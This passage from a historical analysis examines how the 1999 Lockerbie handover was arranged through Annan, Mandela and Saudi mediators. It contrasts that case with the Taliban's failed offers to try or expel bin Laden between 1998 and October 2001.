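Annan wrote to Qadhafi on 17 February, enclosing an annex on the issues that still concerned Libya. Its seven paragraphs, which Arzt prints in full, made the following promises:

1. The two men would go from Libya to the Netherlands, where a Scottish court would try them under Scottish law.
2. If convicted, they would serve their sentences in Scotland once any appeal had ended. If not, they could return to Libya "unimpeded".
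3. Nobody intended to interview them about anything unrelated to the trial, and Scottish law allowed them to refuse to see police or intelligence officers. They would "not be used to undermine the Libyan regime".
4. They would live in a separate part of a Scottish prison with a "special international designation". The United Nations would help to monitor their treatment, and the British government would review the arrangements regularly.
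5. They would have free access to lawyers and diplomats, and Libya could keep an official presence in Scotland for that purpose. The prison would meet their religious, health and dietary needs, and clerics could visit.
6. They or their representatives could complain to the British authorities if some aspect of the prison was inhumane, and the authorities would consider the complaint "very carefully".
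7. The Council would suspend the sanctions as soon as Annan reported that the men had reached the Netherlands. Reimposing them would take a new decision, with nine votes in favour and the agreement of all five permanent members.

Little of this required concessions from Britain. The first two paragraphs mostly repeated the August offer, and the last restated the Council's own rules. France had already told Annan in October that Libya had met the Council's separate condition about UTA 772, so the annex did not need to mention it. The new material was about prison, and most of it required Britain only to provide a separate wing and accept some visitors and a Libyan consulate. Arzt points out that if Qadhafi had been certain of an acquittal, he would not have spent months on the conditions in which the men would serve their sentences.

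The form of Annan's letter helped both sides. Only he signed it, and he wrote that Britain and the United States "share the understanding reflected therein". British and UN officials described its contents as clarifications and explanations, and generally avoided calling the process a negotiation. This allowed Britain and the United States, which had publicly promised not to negotiate, to maintain that they had never bargained over their offer. Libya could show that it had obtained written answers to its demands.

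At a press briefing on 25 August 2000, Corell said that his office had written the annex using information from the delegations and that Annan had no part in formulating it (summarised in United Nations, 2000). When reporters asked who had reached the understanding with whom, Corell read them passages from the letter. The letter refers to an understanding "reached with the envoys" of South Africa and Saudi Arabia, neither of which had any authority over the trial.

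### "Undermine the Libyan regime"

Some of the victims' relatives heard about the third paragraph long before they could read it. They feared its last sentence meant that only the two accused would be pursued, and not whoever had given the orders. On the day of the handover, a reporter asked Annan about a letter assuring Libya that the trial would not implicate the regime. He replied that he had sent no letter "with the kind of contents that you refer to". His answer was defensible if the sentence was harmless, but it did not help his credibility once the text came out.

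Bandar, one of the mediators, gave the relatives further reason to worry. CBS News' *Concession In Lockerbie Case?* reported an interview with him that a London-based Arabic newspaper published four days after the handover. He said Britain and the United States had agreed that no other Libyan would be arrested or tried, "even if there were existing or new charges". Ray Takeyh, an American analyst, reached a similar view independently of the letter's text. In *An End to the Lockerbie Morass?*, Takeyh (1999) wrote that the deal "insulates the regime from any further blame" and that even a conviction would in effect exonerate Libya's rulers.

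The families asked the State Department, the Foreign Office, the Lord Advocate and members of Congress for Annan's letter, without success. The American and British governments answered that only Annan could release his correspondence. He released the letter in August 2000, eighteen months after writing it, because the defence lawyers had asked for it.

The same day, the British and American governments published their interpretation of the sentence in a set of questions and answers for the families. They wrote that it belonged to a paragraph about the suspects' right to refuse to see anyone, and that it addressed Libya's fear that the two governments would coerce the men to damage Qadhafi. They said it did not stop prosecutors from following the evidence, even if one of the suspects chose to testify against his superiors. Lord Hardie, the Lord Advocate until early 2000, had already told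 the families that he had seen no document that would limit his freedom to prosecute.

Arzt defends this interpretation with two arguments. First, five of the seven paragraphs concern the men's treatment after a conviction, so the disputed sentence most naturally concerns it too. Second, the letter bound nobody, because a secretary-general cannot make promises on behalf of member states, and neither the Foreign Office nor the State Department could give orders to Scotland's prosecutors.

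The first argument is stronger. The second shows that a promise of immunity would have been unenforceable, but Qadhafi might have believed it anyway, or thought the two governments would be embarrassed to break it. Arzt also mentions, but makes less of, a public statement by a Foreign Office spokesperson about a week before the letter, after Gerwel's meeting with Cook. The spokesperson said that nobody would manipulate the suspects or use them "in any way to undermine the Libyan government". A government trying to hide an immunity deal would be very unlikely to announce its key phrase to reporters.

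Bandar's account is hard to dismiss completely, because he was present at the talks with Qadhafi, while the British and American officials who contradicted him were not. The most likely explanation is that the envoys told Qadhafi the assurance promised more than its drafters intended. Corell declined to explain the sentence, saying only that "this language has been provided to us". American prosecutors later charged a third Libyan, Masud, but only after Qadhafi's fall, when a promise to protect his regime would no longer have mattered.

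### Qadhafi asks Libyans to trust Mandela

On 26 February 1999 the Security Council reviewed the sanctions, and Britain and the United States said that thirty days was a reasonable time for Libya to decide. Leopold (1999) reported for Reuters that some diplomats thought this deadline had made a handover within the month less likely, because it had angered Libya. Annan tried to soften it by saying that the Council "did not offer an ultimatum" and had only discussed a reasonable period for a reply.

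In a speech in Benghazi on 2 March, Qadhafi said that a final agreement was near and asked the Libyan people to trust Mandela and the Saudis, who "asked us to accept" the arrangement. In Rowe's fuller version, Qadhafi added that he considered Mandela's word "stronger than a Security Council resolution".

Qadhafi had defied the Security Council for seven years, and when he was about to do most of what it had ordered, he told Libyans in a speech that he was granting a request from friends. Leaders seldom provide such direct evidence of political cover, a reason they can give supporters for a concession. He had confirmed the understanding to Mandela three weeks earlier, which suggests that the speech was meant more to justify a decision than to announce a change of mind. The speech does not show that he would have refused without the mediators. Asked whether the sanctions had brought about the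 surrender, Annan said he preferred to think they had "played a role", and added that no country likes to be treated as an outcast.

The international lawyers Thomas Franck and Georg Nolte, whom Arzt quotes, argue that a secretary-general can help a government present a settlement to its critics at home as "the product of an irresistible global consensus". Qadhafi did not use Annan in this way. Most Libyans saw the United Nations as the body that had grounded their aircraft, and would have heard a request from it as another order. He needed to name people whom his audience saw as on Libya's side.

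Mandela flew to Tripoli on 18 March, and Bandar unexpectedly joined him. Barrouhi (1999), also for Reuters, quotes a diplomat there who took this as a sign that a decision was close. The Los Angeles Times' *Libya Vows to Hand Over Suspects in Pan Am Bombing* reports that they talked with Qadhafi late into the night. The next day Mandela appeared before the People's Congress with Qadhafi and announced that Libya would make the men available to Annan "on or before 6 April". Lashmar (1999), in *Mandela does Lockerbie deal*, reports that Mandela was reading from a Libyan letter to Annan, which the Inter Press Service attributes to the foreign minister, Omar al-Muntasser. In the letter, Libya accepted that the men would serve any sentence in Scotland, under United Nations supervision.

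A foreign president had thus announced Libya's decision to its own parliament. The handover date was also convenient, because it fell about a week after the thirty-day deadline, so Libya did not deliver the men by the date its opponents had set. The announcement itself came within the thirty days, which was enough for London and Washington. Nobody appears to have explained why the handover date was chosen.

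Corell had planned a discreet operation, but two or three days beforehand the United Nations learned that Libya was inviting many governments to watch. Annan admitted that his team's attempts at secrecy were "out of the window" and that they had wondered what sort of party would meet them. On 5 April Libya put the two men on the plane in front of a crowd. If it had felt humiliated by the surrender, it would presumably have preferred to carry it out at night.

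Later that year Mandela said that "friendship and trust" between South Africa and Libya had played a significant part in the solution, a remark that The Lockerbie Case (2013) reprinted after his death. The record supports him, but it also shows that the solution depended on Saudi access to Clinton and a United Nations process that could end the sanctions, neither of which Mandela could offer by himself.

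### Suspended or lifted

The fear that Qadhafi had described to Annan in the tent was partly justified, because the men's arrival would only suspend the sanctions. The Council would lift them once Annan had reported that Libya had complied with the rest of its demands, and his report was due within ninety days. In late February Abuzed Omar Dorda, Libya's ambassador to the United Nations, accused Washington of a "hidden agenda" because the surrender would bring only a suspension. For flights and trade, suspending the sanctions was almost the same as lifting them, since any permanent member could veto their return. But until the Council lifted them, Libya officially had not met all of its demands.

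At his press conference on 5 April, Annan said the report would have to cover terrorism and compensation for the victims' families. He said there was no agreement on compensation, though he thought the commitment was "more or less there". Muntasser's letter had in fact promised payment if the court found the men guilty. In July Annan said he could not recommend lifting the sanctions because the trial had not begun, so he could not yet judge whether Libya was cooperating with it. He also had to certify that Libya had given up terrorism, although the United Nations has no intelligence service to check this.

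In February 2001, after Megrahi's conviction, Mandela, by then out of office, accused Britain and the United States of having "moved the goal posts". The two governments were insisting that Libya admit official responsibility for the bombing, disclose all it knew, renounce terrorism and pay compensation. Mandela called the demand about responsibility "totally unacceptable" unless someone could show that Qadhafi had given the orders. He said that his own intelligence services had often acted without telling him. Arzt replies that under international law a state is responsible for what its agents do, whether or not its leader knew.

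The documents contradict Mandela on the main point. Under the annex, the sanctions would be "suspended", and the letter he had read out in Tripoli made lifting them depend on a further report from Annan. His complaint about the conditions has more merit. Only two of the four, disclosure and the renunciation of terrorism, appear expressly in the Council's resolutions. The other two come from a British and American demand of November 1991, to which the Council had asked Libya to give a "full and effective response". Libya had known about them for years, but a mediator trying to close a deal in 1999 had little reason to dwell on them.

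British officials suspected that Mandela had gone further than that. *Mandela's 'unhelpful' mediation over Lockerbie bombing* (Cordon, 2022) describes papers released in 2022, which show that he telephoned Blair in March 2001 to say that Qadhafi had asked him to negotiate. Mark Sedwill of the Foreign Office wrote that Mandela was "at best, suffering from selective memory" and had probably confused his own proposals with what Britain had undertaken. Sedwill also thought it likely that Mandela had "promised Libya more than we agreed". This was one side's guess during a quarrel, and the quoted passages do not record what Mandela had told Qadhafi. But it fits Bandar's claim about immunity, which also went well beyond the written terms. Britain had refused to talk to Libya, so it depended on other people's versions of what it had said.

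Blair met Mandela in April. Mandela proposed that if Megrahi lost his appeal, Libya might pay compensation voluntarily rather than as a legal duty, which would have been another face-saving formula. He warned that if Britain insisted on holding Qadhafi legally accountable, Qadhafi would fight the claim with Mandela's support. John Sawers, Blair's foreign policy adviser, was relieved that Mandela had not repeated his accusation of bad faith, and suggested that Britain might "use Mandela back against Gaddafi" if Libya rejected a reasonable offer. The Council finally lifted the sanctions in September 2003, after Libya had accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials and agreed to pay the families.

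## The Taliban's offers to try or expel bin Laden, 1998 to August 2001

In June 1998, Saudi Arabia asked the Taliban to give up Osama bin Laden, the Saudi founder of al-Qaeda, who had called on Muslims that February to kill Americans anywhere in the world. The Saudi envoy was Prince Turki bin Faisal, head of Saudi intelligence and brother-in-law of Prince Bandar, the mediator in the Lockerbie case.

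Sudan, bin Laden's previous host, had already tried to hand him over conditionally. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement No. 5*, an interim report of the official American inquiry into the 2001 attacks, Sudan offered in early 1996 to expel him to Saudi Arabia and asked the Saudis to pardon him, but they did not want him back. Turki recalled that Sudan's president had wanted a guarantee against prosecution, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Bin Laden flew to Afghanistan in May 1996 and was in Jalalabad when the Taliban captured it that September.

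At first the Taliban made the United States no offer on bin Laden. In March 1997 Mullah Ehsanullah Ehsan, a member of their inner council, asked American diplomats, "To where and how should he be expelled?" and told them that the real problem was Washington's failure to recognise the Taliban government. In April 1998 the Taliban told a visiting American delegation that they did not control bin Laden and that he was no threat.

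The table lists the main proposals that followed. Most of the evidence comes from American diplomatic cables, which *The Taliban File Part IV* (Elias, 2004) summarises.

| Date | Who made it | Terms | Evidence | American response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader | Handover to Saudi Arabia, arranged by a joint committee | Turki's later interviews, with some support from American intelligence | Washington had encouraged the Saudi request |
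| Autumn 1998 | Noor Mohammad Saqib, the Taliban's chief justice | Trial by the Taliban's supreme court, with evidence due by 20 November | Cables and press reports of the time | Sent evidence to the Taliban but dismissed the deadline |
| October 1999 | Omar's office | Unanimous decision by Islamic scholars from Afghanistan, Saudi Arabia and a third country | Press report of the time and a State Department summary | Still demanded a trial, but possibly in an Islamic country |
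| October 1999 | The Taliban | Supervision of bin Laden by the United Nations or the Organisation of the Islamic Conference (OIC), a body of Muslim states | State Department summary and an interview with Omar | None, according to Omar |
| March 2000 | The Taliban interior minister, through Pakistan's ruler | Scholars from Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and perhaps the OIC would consider the evidence | Cable | Replied that Pakistan had already seen the evidence |
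| Not given | Not named | Trial in a third Muslim country, no death penalty, and a statement of what the Taliban would gain | Later newspaper report on declassified cables | Insisted on an American trial, according to the newspaper |
| February 2001 | Taliban representatives | A hint that they might trade bin Laden for recognition | Cable | No agreement followed |

### Prince Turki's mission

In the spring of 1998 the Saudi government broke up bin Laden's plot to attack American forces in the kingdom with portable missiles. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, then visited Riyadh, and Crown Prince Abdullah agreed to try secretly to have the Taliban expel bin Laden "for eventual delivery to the United States or another country". Within days a New York grand jury indicted bin Laden under seal. Tenet advised against other options, such as a covert operation, while the Saudis tried.

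Turki described his visits in an interview that Khashoggi published in *Kingdom has big role to play in Afghanistan* (2001). The Taliban had promised that bin Laden would not harm Saudi interests, and Turki based his request in June on that promise. Omar agreed to hand bin Laden over and proposed a joint committee to arrange the details. In July Wakil Ahmed Muttawakil, an adviser to Omar who later became foreign minister, travelled to Saudi Arabia and confirmed the decision.

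The Saudi route could have worked as a face-saving formula. Omar would have been keeping his word to one of only three governments that recognised his own, and would not have had to deal with Washington. However, Turki's account mentions only a handover to Saudi Arabia, not the later delivery that Abdullah had discussed with Tenet. If Omar suspected this second step, the route offered him much less political cover.

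On 7 August al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. The United States fired cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan on 20 August. When Turki returned to Kandahar in September with the head of Pakistani intelligence, Omar went back on his promise. The Commission's staff found that Omar lost his temper and denounced the Saudi government, and that the visitors walked out. Turki says he warned Omar that he would regret the decision and that the Afghan people would suffer for it. Saudi Arabia then cut off official aid, recalled its diplomats and expelled the Taliban's representatives.

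Reports of what Turki said in 2001 differ on what changed Omar's mind. According to Dawn, he said the Taliban had reneged after the American missile strikes. Arab News, in *There is enough proof against Bin Laden*, dates the change to the embassy bombings. The strikes seem the more likely cause, because the Taliban's position hardened in the days after them and two Taliban religious leaders ruled that Muslims had to protect bin Laden. Handing him over would then have looked like giving in to an attack. But Turki also left in September believing that Omar and bin Laden thought alike. If he was right, the June promise may never have been firm.

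Turki had reasons to tell the story this way. Relatives of people killed in the 2001 attacks sued him, alleging that he had promised the Taliban oil and money in return for *not* extraditing bin Laden. Swan (2023) suggests that the lawsuit made him keen to put his own version on record when Commission staff interviewed him in London in October 2003. Snell (2003) wrote up the interview in *Memorandum for the Record*. A US court dismissed the case against Turki in 2005.

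Other evidence supports Turki on the main point. A press summary in AfroCubaWeb's *Mala Lengua* shows that he had told a newspaper about the June agreement by August 1999, so he did not invent it in response to the lawsuit. The Commission's staff also found that the United States had information corroborating what Abdullah told President Clinton about the talks. Cole (2004), in *Pakistan's Support for Taliban in 1990s*, cites an American cable as evidence that Turki's 1998 visit involved an attempt to restrain bin Laden.

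The Taliban blamed the Saudis for the failure. In November 1998 Muttawakil told Alan Eastham, the deputy head of the American embassy in Pakistan, that his side had given Saudi Arabia "an authentic proposal" and that only "Saudi pride" stood in the way. He may have meant the June agreement or some later version of it. The Taliban had some reason to doubt that the Saudis wanted bin Laden, since Saudi Arabia had refused to take him in 1996. According to the embassy's sources, press reports that the Saudi interior minister had cleared bin Laden of two bombings in the kingdom also made the Taliban less flexible that autumn.

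Turki returned to Kandahar in June 1999 without result. In a memoir discussed in New Lines' *Ex-Saudi Intelligence Head Weighs In on Afghanistan*, he calls the Taliban "uncivilised and impossible to deal with", but says the Saudis saw no other way to get bin Laden extradited. The Saudi Gazette (2021) reports that he gave Saudi television a shorter account, in which Omar refused the request.

### Trial by the Taliban's supreme court

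Two days after the missile strikes, Omar telephoned the State Department and asked for proof that bin Laden had been involved in the bombings. The call seems to have been his only direct conversation with an American official. The department sent an outline of its case the next day, but the Taliban considered it "too general" to justify surrendering bin Laden.

The Taliban's supreme court then took up the case and by early November had set a deadline of 20 November for evidence. The Feminist Majority Foundation's *Taliban Refuse to Hand Over bin Laden Without Proof* quotes James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, as responding that there was "no expiration date on terrorist acts of this kind". When the deadline passed, Saqib declared bin Laden "a man without sin". The foundation's *Bin Laden Cleared of Charges* quotes the White House's reply, which began "Without commenting on the rigor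 of the Taliban judicial system".

Saqib still maintained the following August, Anger reported in *U-S* (1999), that nobody had produced any evidence. This was misleading at best, because Muttawakil had told Eastham about a week after the verdict that the Americans had supplied video evidence, but that the Taliban had not given it to the court because it contained "nothing new". The court in Kabul therefore acquitted bin Laden without seeing material that the Taliban had received, whereas in the Lockerbie case the accusers gave the Libyan judge no evidence.

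Common Dreams (2010) interprets the trial more favourably, as an attempt to convict bin Laden so that the Taliban could hand him to the Saudis. A conviction would have helped Omar present a surrender as the enforcement of Afghan law, but it is hard to see why a government that wanted a conviction would have withheld the video. However, Muttawakil said that the leaders in Kandahar did not think the verdict had settled the matter.

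At one of two meetings with an American diplomat in late 1998, an aide to Omar, apparently Muttawakil, suggested that the United States kill bin Laden or arrange his assassination. According to Voice of America's *US Held Secret Meetings with Taleban in 1998*, he feared that Afghans would reject the Taliban if they expelled bin Laden and he ended up in American hands. An assassination would have spared the Taliban a public decision, but it could not have served as a surrender because bin Laden would not have lived to stand trial. The suggestion was also hard to reconcile with Muttawakil's complaint to Eastham in December that the missile strikes had been a crime against innocent Afghans.

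### Scholars, monitors and a third country

On 15 October 1999 the Security Council agreed to impose sanctions unless the Taliban gave up bin Laden by 14 November, and it added an arms embargo in December 2000. In response to the first vote, Omar's office said bin Laden was an Islamic issue that only scholars from Afghanistan, Saudi Arabia and a third country could resolve (Anger, *Taleban / Bin Laden*, 1999). The scholars would have to agree unanimously, so the Afghan scholars, whom the Taliban would presumably have chosen, could have blocked any surrender.

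The scholars' intended role is also unclear. Anger understood that they would advise the Taliban on a solution, but the National Security Archive's *U.S. Pressed Taliban to Expel Usama bin Laden Over 30 Times* (2004), drawing on a State Department summary from July 2001, describes the proposal as a trial.

Michael Sheehan, the State Department's coordinator for counterterrorism, also showed some flexibility in his response. In an interview quoted in *Pursuing Bin Laden* (Warner 1999), he said that the Taliban could send bin Laden to a third country, possibly an Islamic one, for trial, and that he would be "very willing" to discuss how. A year later, a Pakistani newspaper reported that William Milam, the American ambassador to Pakistan, had told the Taliban the same thing (OODA Loop 2000). American and Taliban officials were meeting in Frankfurt that week.

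These statements contradict Dawn, which reported from declassified documents that American officials never softened their demand for a trial in the United States. The Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *U.S. presses for Pakistan's help to get bin Laden* reported that the Taliban had refused a trial in a third country. Still, Sheehan named no country, court or body of law. The cables that Elias summarises contain nothing like the draft treaty and legislation of the Lockerbie offer. Omar could reasonably have doubted that a remark in a radio interview was a firm offer. Early in 2000 Sheehan met Taliban representatives in person, but they made no progress on bin Laden.

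In October 1999 the Taliban also suggested that the OIC or the United Nations monitor bin Laden in Afghanistan. Omar later complained that he had received no reply, according to WorldWide Religious News' *Taliban invalidates bin Laden's orders*. American officials had good reason to distrust promises of supervision. The Taliban had promised to keep bin Laden away from the media, yet in late 1998 he gave two interviews in which he urged Muslims to kill American, British and Israeli civilians. Syedur Rahman Haqqani, a Taliban representative in Pakistan, said they had expected him to renounce terrorism and that he had tricked them. Foreign monitors might have watched him more closely, but the plan would have replaced the trial Washington wanted, not just changed its venue or form.

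In November 1999 a White House counterterrorism group discussed whether the Taliban were looking for "a face-saving way out". By the end of the year the Taliban's council of ministers had voted unanimously to stand by bin Laden.

### Pakistan's suggestions

Officials from Pakistan, the Taliban's main supporter, repeatedly encouraged the Americans to compromise. In October 1998 one of them told Milam that the Taliban wanted to be rid of bin Laden and described three ways to do it. He stressed the option of the United States buying bin Laden for a large sum.

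According to *Diplomacy*, a section of the 9/11 Commission's final report, two senior State Department officials later suggested asking the Saudis to offer the Taliban $250 million for bin Laden. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, objected to a "huge grant to a regime as heinous as the Taliban", and the idea was dropped. The payment would have been a bribe and would have given Omar no political cover, because if it had become public, he would have been seen as having sold his guest.

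The suggestions reported in Dawn were closer to the Lockerbie model. They included a trial in a third Muslim country and an American assurance that bin Laden would not face the death penalty. The newspaper doesn't identify who made them or when, though it places them among Pakistan's efforts to arrange a compromise. The assurance was probably meant for a trial in the United States, because a promise from Washington would not have bound a court in another country. Governments often give such assurances in extradition cases, and this one would have been a small concession for the Americans if it had brought bin Laden before a judge.

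General Pervez Musharraf, who seized power in Pakistan in October 1999, passed on another version of the proposal for a scholars' panel. On 26 March 2000 he told Thomas Pickering, the under secretary of state, that the Taliban's interior minister had raised the possibility of a council drawn from Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and perhaps the OIC. According to Dawn's *Mullah Omar asked Musharraf to bomb Kandahar*, Musharraf credited the minister with only a "little bit" of flexibility. As he described it, the council had no Afghan members, which would have removed the Afghan veto. Pickering did not take up the idea, and pointed out that the United States had recently given Pakistan a full presentation of the evidence.

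Pakistan was badly placed to mediate. The National Security Archive's *Pakistan's Bin Laden Policy* (2011) shows that in 1998 Pakistani officials called bin Laden a problem between the United States and the Taliban. Musharraf urged Omar to get rid of him but never threatened to withdraw Pakistan's help. When the head of Pakistani intelligence visited Kandahar, Omar apologised for the trouble his policies were causing and suggested that Pakistan might like to start shelling the city. Omar treated Pakistan's request as safe to refuse, unlike Qadhafi, who had used Mandela's as a reason to yield.

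### The duty to a guest, Islamic law and the evidence

The Taliban gave three main reasons for keeping bin Laden. Mullah Abdul Jalil, a close associate of Omar, gave all three to Sheehan and Karl Inderfurth, the assistant secretary of state for South Asia, at a meeting on 3 February 1999. Inderfurth recalls in the Los Angeles Times' *Face to Face With the Taliban* that Jalil called bin Laden an honoured guest because of his part in the war against the Soviet Union. Jalil said bin Laden was becoming a burden, but Afghan hospitality did not allow the Taliban to force him out. Jalil also argued that the Taliban's conduct followed Islamic law, and he demanded evidence.

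The duty to a guest is based in Pashtunwali, the honour code of the Pashtuns, the ethnic group from which the Taliban came. It obliges a host to protect anyone who asks for refuge, even an enemy. But the Taliban gave inconsistent accounts of how far this duty constrained them. Muttawakil told Milam that Afghans would overthrow the Taliban if they handed bin Laden over, while the Taliban's envoy to the United Nations said that very few Afghans wanted him there and that 80 per cent of Taliban officials opposed his presence. The envoy named Omar as the main reason that bin Laden stayed.

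The Independent also reported a split in 1998, with those closest to Omar promising to defend bin Laden to "the last drop of Afghan blood". There may have been many opponents, but they had little power, and Omar had at least one of them executed.

If Turki's account of June 1998 is right, Omar was willing, at least for a few weeks, to send bin Laden to a Muslim government, so he did not think the duty to a guest ruled out every surrender. The Taliban might therefore have accepted a ruling by respected scholars as a release from that duty, because they recognised the scholars' authority.

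The Islamic-law argument was that a Muslim should not face non-Muslim judges. On a related question, Muslim jurists have long disagreed about whether a ruler may promise to return Muslims who flee from non-Muslim territory. The Prophet Muhammad made such a promise to Mecca, then under non-Muslim rule, in the treaty of Hudaybiyya in 628. Jurists of the Hanafi school, which the Taliban follow, generally held that later rulers could not, though other schools allowed it in some circumstances. The precedent fits a man accused of mass murder poorly, because the fugitives from Mecca were converts escaping their families and clans. At most, the objection to non-Muslim judges supported a refusal to send bin Laden to America, and it gave the Taliban no reason to reject a trial before Muslim judges in another country.

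Turki thought the Taliban did not understand diplomacy. He cited their handling of a Russian transport plane that they forced down in 1995. Pakistan advised them to keep the aircraft and its cargo of weapons but let the crew go. The Taliban replied that Russia must first list everyone killed or missing during the Soviet occupation, and that the relatives of the dead would have to agree. The demand astonished Turki, but it resembles customary Afghan justice, which gives a victim's family a say in what happens to the offender. This resemblance suggests that the Taliban's appeals to custom were not always excuses invented for the Americans.

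Of the three reasons, the demand for evidence is the hardest to take at face value. Sheehan answered Jalil by going through the indictment in detail, and Inderfurth says the Taliban never responded to the further information the United States sent. In May 2001, after a public trial, a New York jury convicted four of bin Laden's followers over the embassy bombings. Fox News' *Taliban* reported that a Taliban official called the verdicts "unfair" and said the group would not hand bin Laden to America "under any circumstances".

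### Why Washington wanted a trial

By late 1998 American officials were asking the Taliban to expel bin Laden to a country that would bring him to justice. The demand allowed a trial outside the United States but ruled out simple exile. A 1995 presidential directive had given the highest priority to returning wanted terrorists for prosecution, and bin Laden had been under American indictment since June 1998.

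Sudan had let bin Laden leave in 1996 without any arrangement for a trial, and he had rebuilt his organisation in Afghanistan. When Omar hinted in the autumn of 1999 that bin Laden might leave, Clarke's staff thought Somalia his most likely destination and also considered Chechnya, Iraq, Libya and Yemen. Expulsion to any of these would have let the Taliban escape the sanctions while bin Laden continued to plan attacks. The Americans also distrusted assurances that he was under control. According to one intelligence report, bin Laden said that Omar had left him free to act in any country and had asked only that he not claim responsibility for attacks in Pakistan or Saudi Arabia.

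In February 2001 Muttawakil wrote for the Taliban to Colin Powell, secretary of state in the new Bush administration, asking him to reconsider American policy and repeating that nothing linked bin Laden to terrorism. The Taliban also hinted that they might exchange bin Laden for recognition, which Ehsan had named as the real issue four years earlier. One of their representatives told the Americans that they "wished your missiles had hit him".

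According to Dawn, Jalil told Milam on 2 July that no court had convicted bin Laden and that the Taliban still considered him innocent. On 10 September senior officials in Washington agreed to send an envoy to give the Taliban another chance to expel bin Laden. If that failed, they would covertly support the Taliban's opponents and eventually try to overthrow the regime.

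## The offers of autumn 2001, and whether the Taliban meant them

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and ended the plan for another envoy. Two days later Wendy Chamberlin, the new American ambassador to Pakistan, told Musharraf that there was "absolutely no inclination in Washington" to talk to the Taliban, according to a cable in a National Security Archive collection (2010). Messages still passed through Pakistan and the CIA until mid-October, and the Taliban made several more offers.

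### The first mission to Kandahar

On 17 September General Mahmud Ahmed, the head of Pakistani intelligence, flew to Afghanistan in an American government aircraft to see Omar. He told the Taliban that the United States wanted bin Laden, thirteen of his senior associates and the closure of the training camps. According to a cable in the National Security Archive's *Secret U.S. Message to Mullah Omar* (2011), the Taliban could hand bin Laden "to the International Court of Justice, or extradite him". That court could not have held the trial, which was also true when Libya made a similar suggestion in 1999. The cable reports what Mahmud told the State Department by telephone about his visit, and the wording may have been his own. Still, it suggests that Omar heard, within a week of the attacks, that a trial outside the United States might be acceptable.

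Mahmud said the Taliban's response "was not negative on all these points". Pakistani officials gave reporters more detail, which PBS (2001) broadcast on 18 September. Omar wanted the Taliban's inner council to see evidence of bin Laden's guilt, and the OIC to approve any surrender. If the trial took place abroad, at least one judge had to be a Muslim. This last condition was much easier to meet than the 1999 demand for a unanimous panel of scholars. The OIC condition was more of an obstacle, because it made the surrender depend on an organisation of more than fifty governments.

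### The clerics' request and Bush's reply

Omar also called more than a thousand clerics to Kabul. On 20 September they asked that bin Laden "voluntarily leave Afghanistan for a place of his choice at an appropriate time", in the translation in StrategyPage's *Afghanistan* (2001). They wanted the United States and the OIC to investigate the attacks, and they declared that holy war would become a duty if America did not show restraint.

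The clerics' request gave Omar political cover. He had reportedly promised to follow their advice, and few people in Afghanistan had more authority to tell him that a host could decently ask a guest to leave. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Afghan Clerics Urge Bin Laden to Go*, many observers in the region thought the request amounted to an eviction notice. But on the same day Abdul Salam Zaeef, the Taliban's ambassador to Pakistan, said that the Taliban, as hosts, "cannot and will not tell him to leave". When a reporter asked the Taliban minister Amir Khan Muttaqi when bin Laden would go, he replied, "It will take time" (Taipei Times, 2001).

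The White House objected that bin Laden would only move from one safe harbour to another, as VOA's *White House Rejects Afghan Clerics call to Persuade Osama to Leave Voluntarily* (2001) reported. The objection was fair, given his earlier departure from Sudan. That evening President George W. Bush told Congress that the Taliban must deliver al-Qaeda's leaders "to United States authorities" and close the camps, or share the terrorists' fate. He said these demands were not open to negotiation. Whatever Mahmud had told Omar three days earlier, the public demand now ruled out a neutral venue.

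At first the Taliban said they could not find bin Laden to tell him of the clerics' decision. A week later Zaeef announced that they had told him and that Omar had endorsed the decision (King, 2001, *Taliban say bin Laden advised to leave Afghanistan voluntarily*). Yet when Voice of America interviewed Omar that week and asked whether he would give bin Laden up, he answered, "No. We cannot do that." He said a surrender would mean "that Islam is finished". *Taliban lauds Mullah Omar for defending Osama bin Laden after 9/11* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2020) reprints the exchange. Omar added that if the Taliban had feared an attack, they could have surrendered bin Laden the last time America struck.

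### Smaller steps and secret terms

Mahmud thought Omar was more frightened than he sounded. Before a second mission, Mahmud urged Chamberlin "not to act in anger" and argued that it would be better if Afghans dealt with bin Laden themselves. She replied that Omar had "so far refused to meet even one U.S. demand" and that the trip could not delay military planning. On 28 September Mahmud spent two hours with Jalil, by then deputy foreign minister, and made no progress. Omar would agree only to "think about" the proposals.

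Mahmud had also suggested that Omar make smaller concessions, according to an extract in Defense One (2015) from the memoir of Robert Grenier, the CIA's station chief in Pakistan at the time of the talks. The Taliban could release eight aid workers whom they had arrested for preaching Christianity, hand over some of bin Laden's lieutenants, or let Americans inspect the al-Qaeda camps to see that they were empty. Omar did none of these. This is some of the best evidence against the Taliban's good faith, because releasing the aid workers or opening the camps would not have betrayed a guest. But by then Omar may have regarded even a small concession to America as a humiliation.

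Grenier was holding his own secret talks with Mullah Akhtar Mohammed Osmani, the Taliban commander in southern Afghanistan and in effect Omar's deputy. On 15 September, according to the same Arab America text, Osmani told him that the Taliban would not sacrifice their country for bin Laden. Grenier could offer three options, which the historian Gareth Porter lists in Common Dreams (2011) from the memoirs of George Tenet, the CIA's director. The Taliban could hand bin Laden over, let the Americans find him, or "administer justice themselves, in a way that clearly took him off the table".

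These terms complicate the charge that Washington never offered the Taliban a way to save face. Under the second option, Omar could have stood aside and denied any part in the capture. The third would have left the punishment to Afghans. Osmani turned down all three. According to Foreign Policy's *The Spy Who Tried to Stop the Afghan War* (2015), which summarises Grenier's memoir, Osmani was ready to expel bin Laden but could not persuade Omar. On 2 October, Grenier urged Osmani to overthrow Omar and announce bin Laden's surrender on the radio. Porter writes that Osmani refused, while Foreign Policy reports that he agreed and then changed his mind.

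### The offers in October

By then the Taliban were publicly offering to try bin Laden in Afghanistan if the United States supplied proof. Zaeef repeated the demand for evidence on 5 October, and the American bombing began two days later. On 11 October Bush said the Taliban had a "second chance", and that if they gave up bin Laden he would "reconsider what we're doing to your country". Omar replied on 13 October that there was no move to "hand over anyone", the Southeast Missourian reported.

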